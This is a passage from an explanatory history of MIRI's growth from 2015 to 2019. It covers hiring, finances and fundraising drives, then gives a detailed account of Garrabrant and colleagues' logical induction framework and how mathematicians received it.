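At the beginning of 2015 MIRI had three research fellows: Yudkowsky, Fallenstein and Soares. Soares left research to become director, and LaVictoire, Taylor, Critch and Garrabrant joined, bringing the total to six. MIRI could fairly say that it had doubled its research team, though the net gain was only three people and the count excluded associates and interns.

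MIRI had hoped to add more researchers. In July, it told donors in *Targets 1 and 2* (2015) that two hires it had already arranged would bring the team to five by September. If the summer fundraiser reached its lower target, MIRI would hire one to three of the best people from the workshops and the fellows course, for a total of six to eight. If the fundraiser reached the higher target, MIRI would expand to "a roughly ten-person core research team". It thought this was about as fast as it could grow without a much larger recruitment effort.

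Donors gave more than the higher target, but MIRI ended the year with six researchers, the low end of the range it had set for the lower target. It would have had only seven if Bárász had come. Soares had expected money to be the main constraint again by the end of the year, but MIRI's *End-of-the-year fundraiser and grant successes* (2016) shows that it entered 2016 with enough to operate for more than a year. Its income was still below its new budget, but it had enough money to pay the researchers it could find.

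MIRI kept its goal of ten researchers, which it had never promised to reach by December. During the first half of 2016 it chose to put less effort into hiring so that the new researchers could settle in, which was reasonable when half the team had been there for less than a year. The delay lasted longer than planned. MIRI's *2016 in review* (2017) reports that in March 2017 the institute had seven fellows and assistant fellows and expected to reach ten in another three or four months.

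### The search for a type theorist

MIRI had also planned to spend part of the money on one or two specialists in type theory. Type theory is a family of formal languages in which every expression has a type, such as "whole number". In the richer languages, a theorem is also a type, and its members are its proofs. A computer can therefore check a proof much as it checks that a program never multiplies a number by a name.

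MIRI wanted to use these languages to study the problem of self-trust with working programs. An AI system that builds or improves other AI systems would have to reason about programs much like itself. MIRI's researchers had been studying such reasoning with equations on whiteboards, and they wanted programs that could examine and prove things about other programs written in the same language. Building them would first require describing the language within itself, a project MIRI called "type theory in type theory". As far as MIRI knew in 2015, nobody had done this for Agda, a popular language of this kind.

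Fallenstein and Kumar had already done something similar with HOL, a program for checking proofs. In 2015 they described an endless chain of reasoning systems in which each one trusts the next, provided that none can pass a task along forever. They proved this by machine, so MIRI had some reason to think more could be done. It also hoped the new tools would be useful outside AI. For example, a secure operating system could use them to check whether it was safe to replace its checking program with a more powerful one.

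MIRI advertised the post in March 2016 in *Seeking Research Fellows in Type Theory and Machine Self-Reference*. It wanted one full-time researcher with experience of functional programming, preferably in Agda, Coq or Lean, who would work mostly alone and probably for several years. Other computer scientists had made progress on the problem, but one approach used a logic too weak for MIRI's purposes and another did not let programs represent themselves. MIRI admitted that the task might be much harder than it looked.

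By the middle of 2016 MIRI had hired nobody for the post. Gallagher was working on the project as an intern, and in April eight people had met in Berkeley for a three-day workshop on it. Bourgon expected to fill the post after the next few core hires. In March 2017 MIRI postponed hiring for it by at least another six months, and it later added a note dated 2022 to the advertisement, stating that it was not trying to fill the role.

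MIRI recruited all of its 2015 fellows from people who had attended its workshops, while the research post that it advertised to strangers stayed empty. But MIRI also gave this post a lower priority, so the vacancy does not prove that advertising could not have worked.

### Mathematicians or logicians?

Until 2015, MIRI called nearly all of its research workshops "Logic, Probability, and Reflection", and Löb's theorem came up constantly in its work. In June 2015, someone asked Soares how long formal logic would be "the arena" for MIRI's research. Soares replied that the arena was "math in general". He said that he and his colleagues often used logic, along with probability theory, statistics and linear algebra, and that he expected programming to become much more important once they understood the problems better. Another person in the discussion, who was attending a MIRI decision theory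 workshop at the time, said that not knowing formal logic was proving little of an obstacle.

The staff's training supports what Soares said. Critch studied algebraic geometry and Garrabrant combinatorics, while Taylor came from machine learning. Fallenstein had a bachelor's degree in mathematics from the University of Vienna, and Yudkowsky was self-taught. Among the associates, according to MIRI, Armstrong had a doctorate in mathematics from Oxford and Kosoy had a bachelor's degree in mathematics from Tel Aviv University. Demski had done computer science research on general intelligence and on cognitive architectures, which are designs for how the parts of a mind fit together.

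Two of the associates were closer to logic. Benson-Tilsen was a doctoral student in Berkeley's Group in Logic and the Methodology of Science, and Kumar, at Cambridge, worked on software that checks proofs. Neither was on the core team in 2015. MIRI did not require its recruits to be logicians, but it expected them to learn a good deal of logic. When a software developer asked Soares what to study, he recommended starting with set theory or type theory, followed by AI, and then probability, formal logic and the mathematics of cause and effect.

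## Fundraising and the growth of the budget

In 2015 MIRI told donors how many researchers it would hire at each level of giving. It had more money in every year that followed, but much of the growth came from a few large gifts that it could not count on again. Between 2014 and 2017 yearly contributions rose from $1.2 million to $5.8 million, and spending from $0.9 million to $2.1 million.

### Income, spending and reserves

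The figures below come from MIRI's tax returns, which are listed by year in ProPublica's nonprofit database under *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc*. Net assets are what MIRI owned minus what it owed. The last column gives the part of the contributions that came from Open Philanthropy, which granted MIRI $500,000 in 2016. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2017) records a second grant of $3.75 million over three years.

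| Year | Contributions | Total income | Expenses | Net assets at year's end | From Open Philanthropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | $1,329,419 | $1,722,383 | $702,093 | $1,778,189 | – |
| 2014 | $1,237,556 | $1,127,845 | $947,787 | $2,186,119 | – |
| 2015 | $1,584,114 | $1,659,357 | $1,652,563 | $2,256,838 | – |
| 2016 | $2,277,661 | $2,358,852 | $1,764,736 | $3,103,359 | $500,000 |
| 2017 | $5,846,451 | $5,937,897 | $2,123,167 | $7,646,931 | $1,250,000 |
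| 2018 | $5,518,515 | $5,708,399 | $3,660,550 | $8,905,891 | $1,250,000 (planned) |

MIRI's own reviews give slightly different numbers. For 2015, Bourgon reported contributions of $1,584,109, five dollars less than the return. MIRI's totals for the next two years, $2,285,200 and $5,849,500, are within $8,000 of the returns. It put its spending at $1.73 million in 2016 and just below $2.1 million in 2017, both a little under the returns. MIRI explained that it tracked donations internally in a slightly different way than its financial statements required. The later figures are also better checked, because California requires an independent audit of any charity that raises more than $2 million in a year, and MIRI first raised that much in 2016. Until then, according to MIRI's *Transparency and Financials*, it had published accountants' reviews, which are less thorough.

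The only large disagreement is over MIRI's income in 2014, which was $1,127,845 on the tax return and $1,625,725 in the financial statements. Both figures appear in Civic Intelligence's online copy of the return, *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc*. MIRI had just switched from cash accounting, which counts a gift when the money arrives, to accrual accounting, which counts it when the donor commits to it. The switch produced a one-time adjustment of $663,840, which MIRI had to spread over four years under the tax rules. The financial statements included the last three years' share, $497,880, in 2014 income, and the return did not.

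The return also lists $497,880 of "deferred revenue" among MIRI's liabilities. This seems to be the part of the same adjustment still to be counted in later years, rather than money MIRI owed. If so, the table understates MIRI's reserves by that amount at the end of 2014 and by $331,920 a year later.

Asset sales explain the other unusual figures in the early years. MIRI gained $365,806 from them in 2013 and lost $129,329 in 2014, which is why its total income for 2014 was lower than its contributions.

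### The summer fundraiser of 2015

MIRI's earlier fundraisers usually had a single target and used matching money to encourage donors. For its July and August 2015 fundraiser, MIRI dropped the matching, set five targets, and described what the money would buy at each one (MIRI, 2015).

If MIRI raised $250,000, it would hire one to three more researchers and still have a year's spending in reserve. If it raised $500,000, it would expand to about ten researchers, hire its type theorists, and pay the summer salaries of professors who came to work on problems of shared interest.

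At its third target, $1.5 million, MIRI would hire a "research steward" to spend much of their time recruiting top mathematicians from around the world, and would offer better pay. At $3 million, it would build up its reserves and improve its basic operations, with money left for specialised conferences and for programming tournaments about its open problems. At $6 million, it would start several research teams with very different approaches to alignment, because it did not think its own agenda was the only way to make progress.

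Donors could see from this what an extra gift was likely to do, at least up to $500,000. MIRI described the higher targets more vaguely and gave no team sizes for them.

When the drive closed, Soares (2015) reported $631,957 from 263 donors, an average of about $2,400. Bourgon later corrected the total to $632,011. The drive was MIRI's largest fundraiser up to then, by more than $200,000, and many more people than before gave between $5,000 and $50,000. MIRI passed its second target but was nearly $870,000 short of the third.

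### Who paid in 2015

The summer and winter drives together brought in about $960,000 of the year's $1.58 million. Another $167,000 came from research grants and about $467,000 from gifts at other times.

The grants came from the Future of Life Institute, which distributed Elon Musk's money for AI safety research. In 2015 it awarded $7.1 million to 37 teams, according to its *FLI 2015 Annual Report* (2016). MIRI administered three of the grants. The largest was $250,000 over three years for the agent foundations agenda, above the programme's average of about $190,000. The others were $49,310 for AI Impacts, Katja Grace's independent project on forecasting AI, and $36,750 for Ramana Kumar's work on self-reference in the proof-checking program HOL. MIRI received $166,943 of this money in 2015 and expected about $80,000 in each of the next two years.

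An anonymous donor made a one-time gift of $219,000. The donor probably promised the money in 2015 and paid it later, because MIRI's tax return for the year, also on Civic Intelligence, lists exactly $219,000 in pledges and grants not yet received on 31 December. At least $137,023 more came through Raising for Effective Giving, a fundraising group with close ties to professional poker players, and its partner, the Effective Altruism Foundation.

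These new sources made up for the loss of older ones. Peter Thiel, co-founder of PayPal, stopped supporting MIRI in 2015. His foundation is still on MIRI's list of donors who have given at least $500,000 in total. Bourgon mentioned the withdrawal in one sentence of his review and gave no reason for it.

He also pointed to the end of a large gift from Jed McCaleb, the creator of the Ripple payment system. McCaleb had donated about $500,000 in Ripple's currency, XRP. CoinDesk's *Ripple Creator Donates $500k in XRP to Artificial Intelligence Research Charity* described this as the largest single contribution MIRI had received. By MIRI's count, $526,316 arrived in 2013 and $104,822 in 2014.

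Contributions grew by 28 per cent in 2015, or about $347,000. The anonymous gift accounted for $219,000 of this, and without it they would have grown by 10 per cent. Small donors gave slightly less than in 2014, when a one-day online drive had attracted an unusual number of them. MIRI's income in 2015 did not prove that it could pay a larger staff every year, although it had good reason to expect more support as the field became better known.

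### A larger budget

In December, MIRI (2015) told donors that it planned to spend $1,825,000 over the next twelve months. Existing researchers and research contractors would cost $700,000, and new ones about $150,000. Administrators, including Soares, would cost $475,000. Running costs would be $250,000, including slightly over $100,000 for office rent, and another $250,000 would go to workshops, retreats and other research events. Salaries were modest for the San Francisco Bay Area. In 2016 Soares earned $70,000 and Yudkowsky $122,490, not counting benefits.

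MIRI compared this budget with the roughly $1 million a year it had been used to raising and spending, but most of the increase had already happened in 2015, when expenses rose by 74 per cent to $1.65 million. Spending on conferences and meetings rose from $21,066 to $309,926, presumably because of the six workshops and the summer fellows course. Pay and benefits rose by less, $233,000, even though the number of employees on the returns went from 8 to 13.

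The pattern reversed in 2016, when pay and benefits rose by half to $1.1 million and other costs fell by about a quarter, according to MIRI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* (2024) for that year. MIRI had spent heavily on finding researchers in 2015, and in 2016 it paid their salaries for the full year.

The winter drive ran until 31 December and had four targets. With $150,000, MIRI could hold steady. With $450,000, it would be much more confident of sustaining its growth and might skip the next summer's drive. The other two targets were $1 million and, again, $6 million. A poker player known as Ferruell offered to match up to $50,000 of gifts made through Raising for Effective Giving. The drive brought in $328,148, more than twice the first target but about $122,000 below the second.

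### How long the reserves would last

MIRI set its targets partly by its runway, the number of months it could go on spending from its reserves if no more money came in:

runway in months = reserves ÷ (yearly spending ÷ 12)

At the end of 2015, MIRI had net assets of $2,256,838. Donors had restricted $426,798 of this to particular purposes or periods, leaving $1,830,040 that MIRI could spend freely. MIRI had spent $1,652,563 during the year, or $137,714 a month, and at that rate the unrestricted money would last 13.3 months. Under the new budget of $152,083 a month, it would last 12.0 months.

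MIRI had also told donors in December that it would have a twelve-month runway on 1 January. The exact match with the calculated figure is partly luck, because MIRI made its estimate before the winter drive had finished. The calculation also treats $331,920 of deferred revenue as a debt. If it was not really a debt, the runway was about 14 months.

By the same calculation, MIRI had a runway of 19 months at the end of 2014, with $1,504,553 in unrestricted reserves and spending of $78,982 a month. Its unrestricted reserves grew by more than a fifth in 2015, but its runway shortened by almost six months.

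If an organisation that wants to keep a year's spending in reserve hires a researcher who costs $100,000 a year, it has to raise that amount every year, plus another $100,000 once for the reserve. A large one-time gift can cover the reserve, but paying the salary requires donors who keep giving. In January 2016 MIRI estimated that it would have to take in close to $2 million a year by the middle of 2017 to sustain a team of about ten, roughly $400,000 more than donors had given in 2015.

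### The 2016 fundraiser

MIRI ran only one fundraiser in 2016, from 16 September to 31 October, so that its staff could spend less time asking for money. It set a basic target of $750,000 and higher targets of $1 million and $1.25 million. When the fundraiser began, MIRI had enough money to last about 14 months at its 2017 budget of $2 million to $2.2 million. Reaching the basic target would let it carry out its plans with some caution, and reaching the higher targets would let it hire faster with less risk of falling below a year's reserves. MIRI eventually wanted 13 to 17 researchers and a budget of $3 million to $4 million, and would then probably stop growing.

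MIRI warned at the start of the fundraiser that a few regular donors were giving less than usual. Progress was slow until the last week, when the total almost doubled. The fundraiser brought in $589,248 from 251 donors, about $160,000 less than the basic target. MIRI first counted $589,316 from 247 donors, and its annual review gives $595,947. The figures probably differ because MIRI kept correcting its records.

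Eleven days after the drive ended, MIRI wrote in its *Post-fundraiser update* (2016) that donors might be waiting until the end of the year, as many had done when there was a winter drive, or that support might really be falling. It thought the first explanation more likely but could not yet tell. Its income for the year so far, $1.73 million including $500,000 from Open Philanthropy, would not cover the year's expenses. MIRI wanted to give several potential researchers a three-month trial but could not afford to try all of them. It estimated that an extra $75,000 a year would pay for about one more trial over the next 18 months.

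By 22 December, donors had closed the gap without another official fundraiser. They gave about $430,000 that month, more than in December 2014 or 2015, when MIRI was running winter drives. MIRI had expected only about a fifth of its non-grant donations to come outside the autumn drive. With a drive of $589,000, that would have been about $147,000 over the rest of the year, about a third of what donors gave in December alone.

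The December gifts are good evidence that donors had been waiting. MIRI also found that its 2015 donors gave 89 per cent as much in 2016 as in 2015, compared with an average of 46 per cent for a broad sample of American charities. But some donors may have been persuaded by public recommendations of MIRI in the last weeks of the year from an investment analyst, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and two members of Open Philanthropy's staff.

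A commenter on MIRI's fundraising appeal on the Effective Altruism Forum thought its research record did not easily justify a turnover of $2 million a year, let alone a request for more than $1 million on top. He bet forum member Carl Shulman $1,000 that Open Philanthropy's next evaluation of the research would be no more favourable than its last. He lost, and Shulman had him pay the money to MIRI.

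Contributions in 2016 were 44 per cent higher than in 2015, so MIRI reached its $2 million goal ahead of schedule. Most of the increase came from Open Philanthropy's grant, without which contributions would have risen 13 per cent. Blake Borgeson, a computational biologist who later joined MIRI's board, gave $300,000. The number of donors rose from 491 to 571.

### The cryptocurrency gifts of 2017

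On 30 May 2017 an anonymous investor gave MIRI $1.01 million in ether, the currency of the Ethereum network. MIRI called the donation a surprise in *Updates to the research team, and a major donation* (2017). The gift was the largest single donation MIRI had received and equal to more than half of its 2016 spending.

According to MIRI's *Our all-time largest donation, and major crypto support from Vitalik Buterin* (2021), this donor gave another $15.6 million in 2021. But the current list of top donors on MIRI's website shows the 2017 and 2021 investors as two different people.

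By December, MIRI had raised about $3.16 million, including $1.25 million from Open Philanthropy, passing its $3 million goal for the year. It had also spent less than it had projected in April, because several researchers had left. Because it had grown, MIRI raised its reserve target from a year of spending to a year and a half. It planned to hire about ten people over two years, most of them software engineers, and expected its budget to rise to $2.8 million in 2018 and $3.5 million in 2019 (MIRI 2017).

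MIRI based its targets for the December fundraiser on these plans. If it grew as it hoped and received only Open Philanthropy's next payment, it would enter 2019 with about nine months' runway, but it wanted eighteen. Nine more months at the 2019 budget would cost about $2.6 million. MIRI assumed that a third of its donations before 2019 would arrive during the December drive, so it needed to raise about $875,000 in that drive.

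The middle target, $850,000, was close to this amount and would pay for the full two-year plan. The lowest, $625,000, would let MIRI grow in 2018 but probably not in 2019. With the highest, $1.25 million, MIRI could add people about twice as fast, or pay them more.

Donors gave twice the highest target. MIRI (2018) reported receiving $2,504,625 from 358 donors, two thirds of it in cryptocurrency, mainly bitcoin and ether. Vitalik Buterin, the inventor of Ethereum, gave $763,970 near the end of the drive. Christian Calderon gave $367,575 in bitcoin. Three professional poker players, Dan Smith, Tom Crowley and Martin Crowley, had offered to match gifts to MIRI and nine other organisations. MIRI's donors used up its $300,000 share of the matching money within two weeks.

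These three sources supplied more than half of the total. Another quarter came from 42 people who gave between $5,000 and $50,000. About two thirds of the donors gave less than $500 each, so MIRI had broad support, but it would have missed even its lowest target if it had depended on small gifts.

MIRI acknowledged during the drive that it needed money less urgently than before. It suggested this might be a better year than usual for long-time supporters to consider other projects, although it knew of none where it thought an extra dollar would do more good.

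Cryptocurrency made up about 42 per cent of contributions in 2017 as a whole. MIRI credited this to the boom in cryptocurrency prices, which had made some of its supporters much richer. Other contributions came to about $3.4 million, or roughly $2.1 million without Open Philanthropy's grants, compared with $1.8 million in 2016. MIRI's ordinary support was still growing at a healthy rate, but far more slowly than the total.

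### From saving to spending

MIRI ended 2017 with $7.6 million in net assets, enough for 43 months at the rate it had been spending. Contributions fell by only 6 per cent in 2018, which suggests that the cryptocurrency boom was not the only source of its new income, although another anonymous Ethereum investor helped limit the fall.

Expenses rose by 72 per cent in 2018 and reached $6.05 million in 2019, far above MIRI's forecast of $3.5 million. The $8.9 million it held at the end of 2018 would have lasted 29 months at the 2018 rate of spending, but only 18 months, the reserve MIRI had chosen to hold, at the 2019 rate. It had also nearly met its hiring goal. In December 2019, MIRI (2019) reported a net gain of eight research staff in two years, with a ninth due to start in February, for a team of 20.

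## What the new staff produced: logical induction

The best-known result of MIRI's enlarged team is logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or disproved them. *Logical Induction*, by Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, described the method in September 2016. Of the five authors, only Nate Soares had been on MIRI's staff at the start of 2015. Jessica Taylor joined in August of that year, Andrew Critch in September, and Scott Garrabrant in December, after MIRI had met him at a workshop in May. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen was contributing as a research associate by 2015. MIRI credits the framework to Garrabrant.

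### Two halves of one problem

The problem was logical uncertainty, which ordinary probability theory cannot handle. The theory requires that if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. If the 87,653rd digit of pi is even, then every statement implies that it is, including 1 + 1 = 2. A reasoner would therefore have to be at least as sure that the digit is even as she is that 1 + 1 = 2, even if she had not worked out the digit.

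MIRI wanted a method that would give sensible probabilities to claims about a program before anyone ran it. Being right eventually is easy, since a method could assign any probability until the program was run and then switch to 0 or 1. To give sensible probabilities earlier, a reasoner should respect the logical relations between claims. For example, a program cannot output both 0 and 1 on the same input, so the probabilities of those two outputs should not add up to more than 1. The reasoner should also learn from patterns. If about a tenth of the known digits of pi are 7s, and there is no quick way to compute a distant digit, the probability that it is a 7 should be about 10 per cent.

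Garrabrant led work in late 2015 that split the problem this way, and in April 2016 he and his colleagues published an algorithm for each half.

*Inductive Coherence* (Garrabrant, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2016) dealt with logical relations between claims. For example, a fast program might list claims in groups of three, where exactly one claim in each group is true but the proofs of this get longer and longer. The paper's algorithm gives each group probabilities that approach a total of 1, about as quickly as the program lists the groups and without waiting for the proofs. The algorithm approximates an idealised process that builds a complete set of mathematical beliefs at random. This process runs randomly chosen programs, favouring simple ones, and reads their output as lists of true statements. It accepts a list if it is consistent with everything accepted so far and otherwise discards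 the program. The probability of a statement is the chance that it ends up in the finished set.

*Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays* (Garrabrant, Soares and Taylor, 2016) dealt with patterns. Its algorithm consults many forecasters and follows one with a good record, but the answers arrive later and later, which makes a record hard to judge. Suppose forecasters must predict one coin toss once, the next ten times, the next a hundred times and so on, always before seeing the coin, and the penalty for each prediction is the square of the error. A sensible forecaster says 50 per cent every time and loses a quarter of a point per prediction. A gambler who always says heads loses nothing when right and a whole point when wrong. If two tails and then a head come up, the gambler has lost 11 points after 111 predictions and the sensible forecaster 27.75. If the fourth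 coin lands tails, the gambler has lost 1,011 points and the sensible forecaster 277.75. The lead can keep switching for ever. The algorithm avoids this by comparing forecasters only on predictions they made after learning the answer to the previous one, so that a lucky guess about one coin no longer counts a thousand times.

These two algorithms seemed incompatible. The process behind the algorithm for logical relations discards a program as soon as it contradicts something already accepted, so a program that is right nine times out of ten does no better than one that is always wrong. The algorithm for patterns tolerates mistakes, but it chooses a forecaster afresh for each question. It might use one forecaster for whether a program outputs 0 and another for whether it outputs 1, and both might give 60 per cent, even though the program cannot output both.

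### A market in mathematical statements

Garrabrant's solution combined both kinds of knowledge in a single market. Every statement has a share worth $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false. The share's price is the statement's probability, so a price of 60 cents means 60 per cent. Each day a theorem-prover adds to a list of proved statements, and the algorithm outputs new prices.

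The traders are computer programs. On day n, each trader outputs a formula for how many shares of each statement it will buy or sell, given the prices up to and including that day's. It must produce the formula in polynomial time, so the number of steps may grow no faster than some fixed power of n. The formula must also be continuous, so that a very small change in the prices makes only a small change in the order. A trader therefore cannot jump from buying a full share to selling one at the moment the price reaches 50 cents, but it can shift gradually from one to the other over a very narrow range of prices.

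To judge a trader, one has to value its shares before knowing which statements are true. Garrabrant and colleagues do this by considering every possible "world", meaning every way of labelling all statements true or false, that the theorem-prover's list has not yet ruled out. Write V(n, w) for the total value of the trader's cash and shares on day n if w is the real world. The trader exploits the market if both of these conditions hold:

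- there is a number b such that V(n, w) ≥ −b for every day n and every world w still possible on that day;
- there is no number c such that V(n, w) ≤ c for every such n and w.

A trader exploits a market if it risks only a limited loss while its possible gains have no limit. A market that no polynomial-time trader exploits satisfies the logical induction criterion and is called a logical inductor.

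The criterion weakens a condition from an old argument for the laws of probability. Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti argued that a rational person's odds should never let a bookmaker arrange a "Dutch book", a set of bets certain to lose her money. That condition is too strict for anyone with limited time to think, since a bookmaker can beat her just by knowing a theorem she does not. Garrabrant and colleagues require only that no bookmaker who computes efficiently and limits his risk can win unlimited amounts from her.

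### Selling two claims that cannot both be true

Suppose the market prices two claims at $0.60 each, one that a certain program outputs 0 and the other that it outputs 1. A trader sells one share of each and receives $1.20. At most one of the claims is true, so the trader will owe at most $1.00. It makes $0.20 if one claim is true and $1.20 if neither is, so it profits without having to predict what the program will do.

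One such sale is not exploitation, because the gain is limited. But if the market makes the same mistake about the program's output on input after input, the trader can sell a new pair each time and make at least $0.20 on every one. Before selling the next pair, it must wait until the theorem-prover's list shows that A and B cannot both be true. Until then, there is still a possible world in which both are true and the trader owes $2.00, for a loss of $0.80. If it kept selling in the meantime, its possible losses might have no limit. By waiting, it never risks more than $0.80, and its profits grow without limit. No trader can exploit a logical inductor in this way, so the inductor's prices for such pairs must eventually add up to no more than about 1.

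### How the algorithm finds its prices

The orders depend on the prices, and the algorithm has to account for the orders when it sets the prices. It resolves this circularity with a fixed-point argument.

Suppose the only trader sells p + q − 1 shares of each claim whenever the prices p and q add up to more than 1. A rule then adjusts each price by adding the number of shares the trader wants to buy or subtracting the number it wants to sell. Results below 0 become 0, and results above 1 become 1. If both prices are 0.60, the trader sells 0.20 of a share of each claim, so both prices fall to 0.40. The trader does not trade at those prices, so the rule leaves them unchanged, which makes them a fixed point.

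Repeating the rule does not always lead to a fixed point. If exactly one of the two claims must be true, a trader can also profit by buying both when their prices, p and q, add up to less than 1. Suppose the trader buys 1 − p − q shares of each, where a negative number means a sale. The rule then moves prices of 0.60 and 0.60 to 0.40 and 0.40, and then back again, even though 0.50 and 0.50 is a fixed point. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that at least one fixed point exists as long as the rule is continuous, which is why the traders' formulas have to be continuous.

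At a fixed point, the trader either leaves a claim alone, buys it at exactly $1 or sells it at exactly $0, none of which can earn it a profit. The algorithm tries lists of fractional prices in turn until it finds one close enough to a fixed point that the trader can gain at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars on day n in any world. The trader's total gain over all days is therefore at most $1.

This handles one trader, but the criterion covers every possible efficient trader, so the algorithm combines them into a single "trading firm". There is no general way to tell in advance which programs are fast enough, so the algorithm goes through all possible programs, pairs each with a polynomial time limit, and ignores a program's orders if it overruns. On day n the firm uses the first n traders on this list. It includes a copy of each trader for every whole-number budget b, and scales down any order that could make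 the copy lose more than b dollars. The copy of trader k with budget b trades at a weight of 2 to the power −(k + b), so the firm as a whole can never lose more than $2.

The algorithm sets each day's prices so that the firm can never gain more than $1 in total. If an efficient trader could exploit the market, the firm would receive a fixed fraction of that trader's unlimited profits and exceed this limit. So no efficient trader can exploit the market.

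### Digits of pi

A trader can also profit from a pattern without using any logical relation. Suppose the market prices a series of claims that very distant digits of pi are 7s at 0.05 each. A trader that buys 100 of these shares pays $5 and, if a tenth of the digits are 7s, gets back about $10. It can limit its risk by never holding more than one share whose outcome is still unknown, and it can keep going forever. If the price were 0.15, it would profit by selling. The prices for later and later digits therefore have to approach 0.10.

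The theorem applies only if the digits are unpredictable, meaning that no efficient rule, even one that uses the market's own prices, can pick out a group of these claims that are true more or less often than a tenth of the time. In 2016, nobody had proved that the digits of pi meet this condition. If such a rule existed, some trader would use it and the prices would come to reflect it. Once the theorem-prover has settled a digit, the price of a claim about that digit moves to 0 or 1.

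Logical induction can combine the two abilities because its traders, unlike the forecasters in the earlier algorithm, do not have to predict anything. One trader may use only the fact that two claims cannot both be true, and another only the frequency of 7s. Each corrects the prices that its information bears on.

### What follows from the criterion

Garrabrant and colleagues listed 17 properties that earlier writers had wanted from a reasoner of this kind. They designed their algorithm to have just two of them: a computer can run it, and efficient traders cannot exploit it. They then proved that ten more follow. This is the best reason to think the criterion describes something real about good reasoning, since an ad hoc rule would be unlikely to imply so many other desired properties.

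A logical inductor can therefore become confident in mathematical claims before they are proved. Suppose a slow program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, although nobody can prove this for all inputs at once. For every large enough n, the inductor will by day n give a probability close to 1 to the claim that the program outputs 0, 1 or 2 on input n, even if running the program on that input would take centuries. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to the mathematician G. H. Hardy, who could come to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved formulas after checking enough of them.

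The probability assigned to each statement also converges, and the limits obey the laws of probability. If the axioms can neither prove nor refute a statement, its limit is strictly between 0 and 1.

A logical inductor can also assign probabilities to statements about itself. One example is the sentence "the price of this sentence will be below 80 cents on day n". Traders should buy if the price is below 80 cents, since the sentence is then true, and sell if it is higher, since the sentence is then false. For large n the price is so close to 80 cents that no efficient trader can reliably tell whether it will be above or below.

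MIRI cared most about how a logical inductor's current beliefs relate to its future ones. Roughly, on the condition that it will later assign a claim a probability above 95 per cent, it already assigns that claim a probability of about 95 per cent or more. This property is relevant to Vingean reflection, the problem of trusting a more capable successor. Löb's theorem rules out a general proof of such trust, but a logical inductor needs only a high probability. MIRI had seen no major advance on this problem since late 2012 and had planned to give it less attention in 2016, but it rated that year's progress as "modest-to-strong" because logical induction also helped with several open problems about agents that build successors.

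### Why nobody can use it

The algorithm is far too slow to run on anything of interest. Each day it has to search through possible price lists and check every combination of true and false for the statements the firm trades, which double in number with each added statement. Garrabrant and colleagues did not intend it for practical use. They compared it with Ray Solomonoff's theory of ideal prediction, which no computer can carry out exactly. Many working methods in machine learning share that theory's basic idea of rewarding experts who predict well.

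The guarantees also hold only in the long run, so a market that meets the criterion can still have unreliable prices on any particular day. If someone set every price to zero on day 23, the market would still be a logical inductor, because no trader can make an unlimited profit from one bad day.

There is also no general way to calculate how long a provable statement's price will take to get close to 1. Suppose a program could calculate, for any statement, the day by which its price would be within any chosen distance of 1 if the statement were provable. The price of an unprovable statement settles below 1, so it would miss one of these deadlines. One could then find out whether any statement is provable by looking for a proof and a missed deadline at the same time. Logicians have long known that no program can determine this for every statement in a theory that covers arithmetic.

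A logical inductor also cannot concentrate on the question its user needs answered. No computable method can have all 17 properties, because one of them conflicts with some of the others. That property requires a reasoner to become certain of a general law as it sees more and more of the cases.

Shannon's description of ideal chess was the model for the agent foundations agenda. Logical induction is a similar kind of result for one of the agenda's problems, but in 2016 nobody had a practical approximation of it.

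### How mathematicians received it

Qiaochu Yuan presented the work on a mathematics blog the month it appeared (Yuan 2016, *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction*). He was excited by it and hoped other mathematicians would take an interest. He thought it might eventually help explain the informal probability arguments mathematicians use, such as a recent one that there are no Fermat primes beyond those already known.

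David Corfield, who had written a book chapter on degrees of belief in mathematics, replied that the paper seemed to offer little on what gives a mathematician good reason to believe a conjecture, which he thought was often analogy. He also quoted John Morgan, who said that experts had not agreed on whether the Poincaré conjecture was true until William Thurston made it part of a broader conjecture. Thurston's evidence for the broader conjecture did not bear directly on Poincaré's, but it convinced experts of both.

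Benson-Tilsen answered that logical inductors do pick up some analogies. If an efficient program can list pairs of statements from two fields, and the statements in each pair are usually true or false together, the probabilities will come to reflect this. Mike Shulman found this interesting but doubted that many real analogies could be written out as such lists. Benson-Tilsen agreed, and argued more broadly that if mathematicians' creative leaps follow some efficient procedure, then some trader uses it, and the market must end up at least as accurate as the mathematicians. This is true but has little practical value, because that trader may be very far down the firm's list and nobody can say how long the prices would take to catch up.

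Yuan thought that how people use analogy was probably a question for cognitive science, while the paper was about how an ideal mathematician with limited computing power should reason. The discussion was friendly and well informed, but it was only one blog thread. Critch spoke on logical induction at Princeton, Harvard and MIT in 2016, and Open Philanthropy later counted the result in MIRI's favour.

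In October 2016 Soares called the amount of time staff spent drafting write-ups one of MIRI's main mistakes of the year, and MIRI planned to write fewer papers in 2017.

### What others have built on it

MIRI's researchers began applying logical inductors to decision theory before the end of 2016. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, by Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, gave a shorter account of the logical induction criterion in July 2017.

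Later researchers have also used markets to model a reasoner with limited computing power. *Market-based Architectures in RL and Beyond* (2025) groups logical induction with a newer model, the "boundedly rational inductive agent". This model makes decisions as well as predictions, and it gives each decision to the trader that bids the most for it. The paper treats the main results on both models as exact versions of the efficient market hypothesis, the idea in economics that nobody can consistently beat the market.

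*Math for AI safety* (2026), which invites mathematicians to work in the field, connects logical induction with the cooperating programs that Patrick LaVictoire studied before he joined MIRI. Because such a program waits for a proof, it treats an opponent it has almost finished analyzing the same as one it has not analyzed at all. With a logical inductor, it could instead assign a probability to the opponent's cooperation and revise that probability while it searched for a proof.

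## Open Philanthropy's review of MIRI and its two grants

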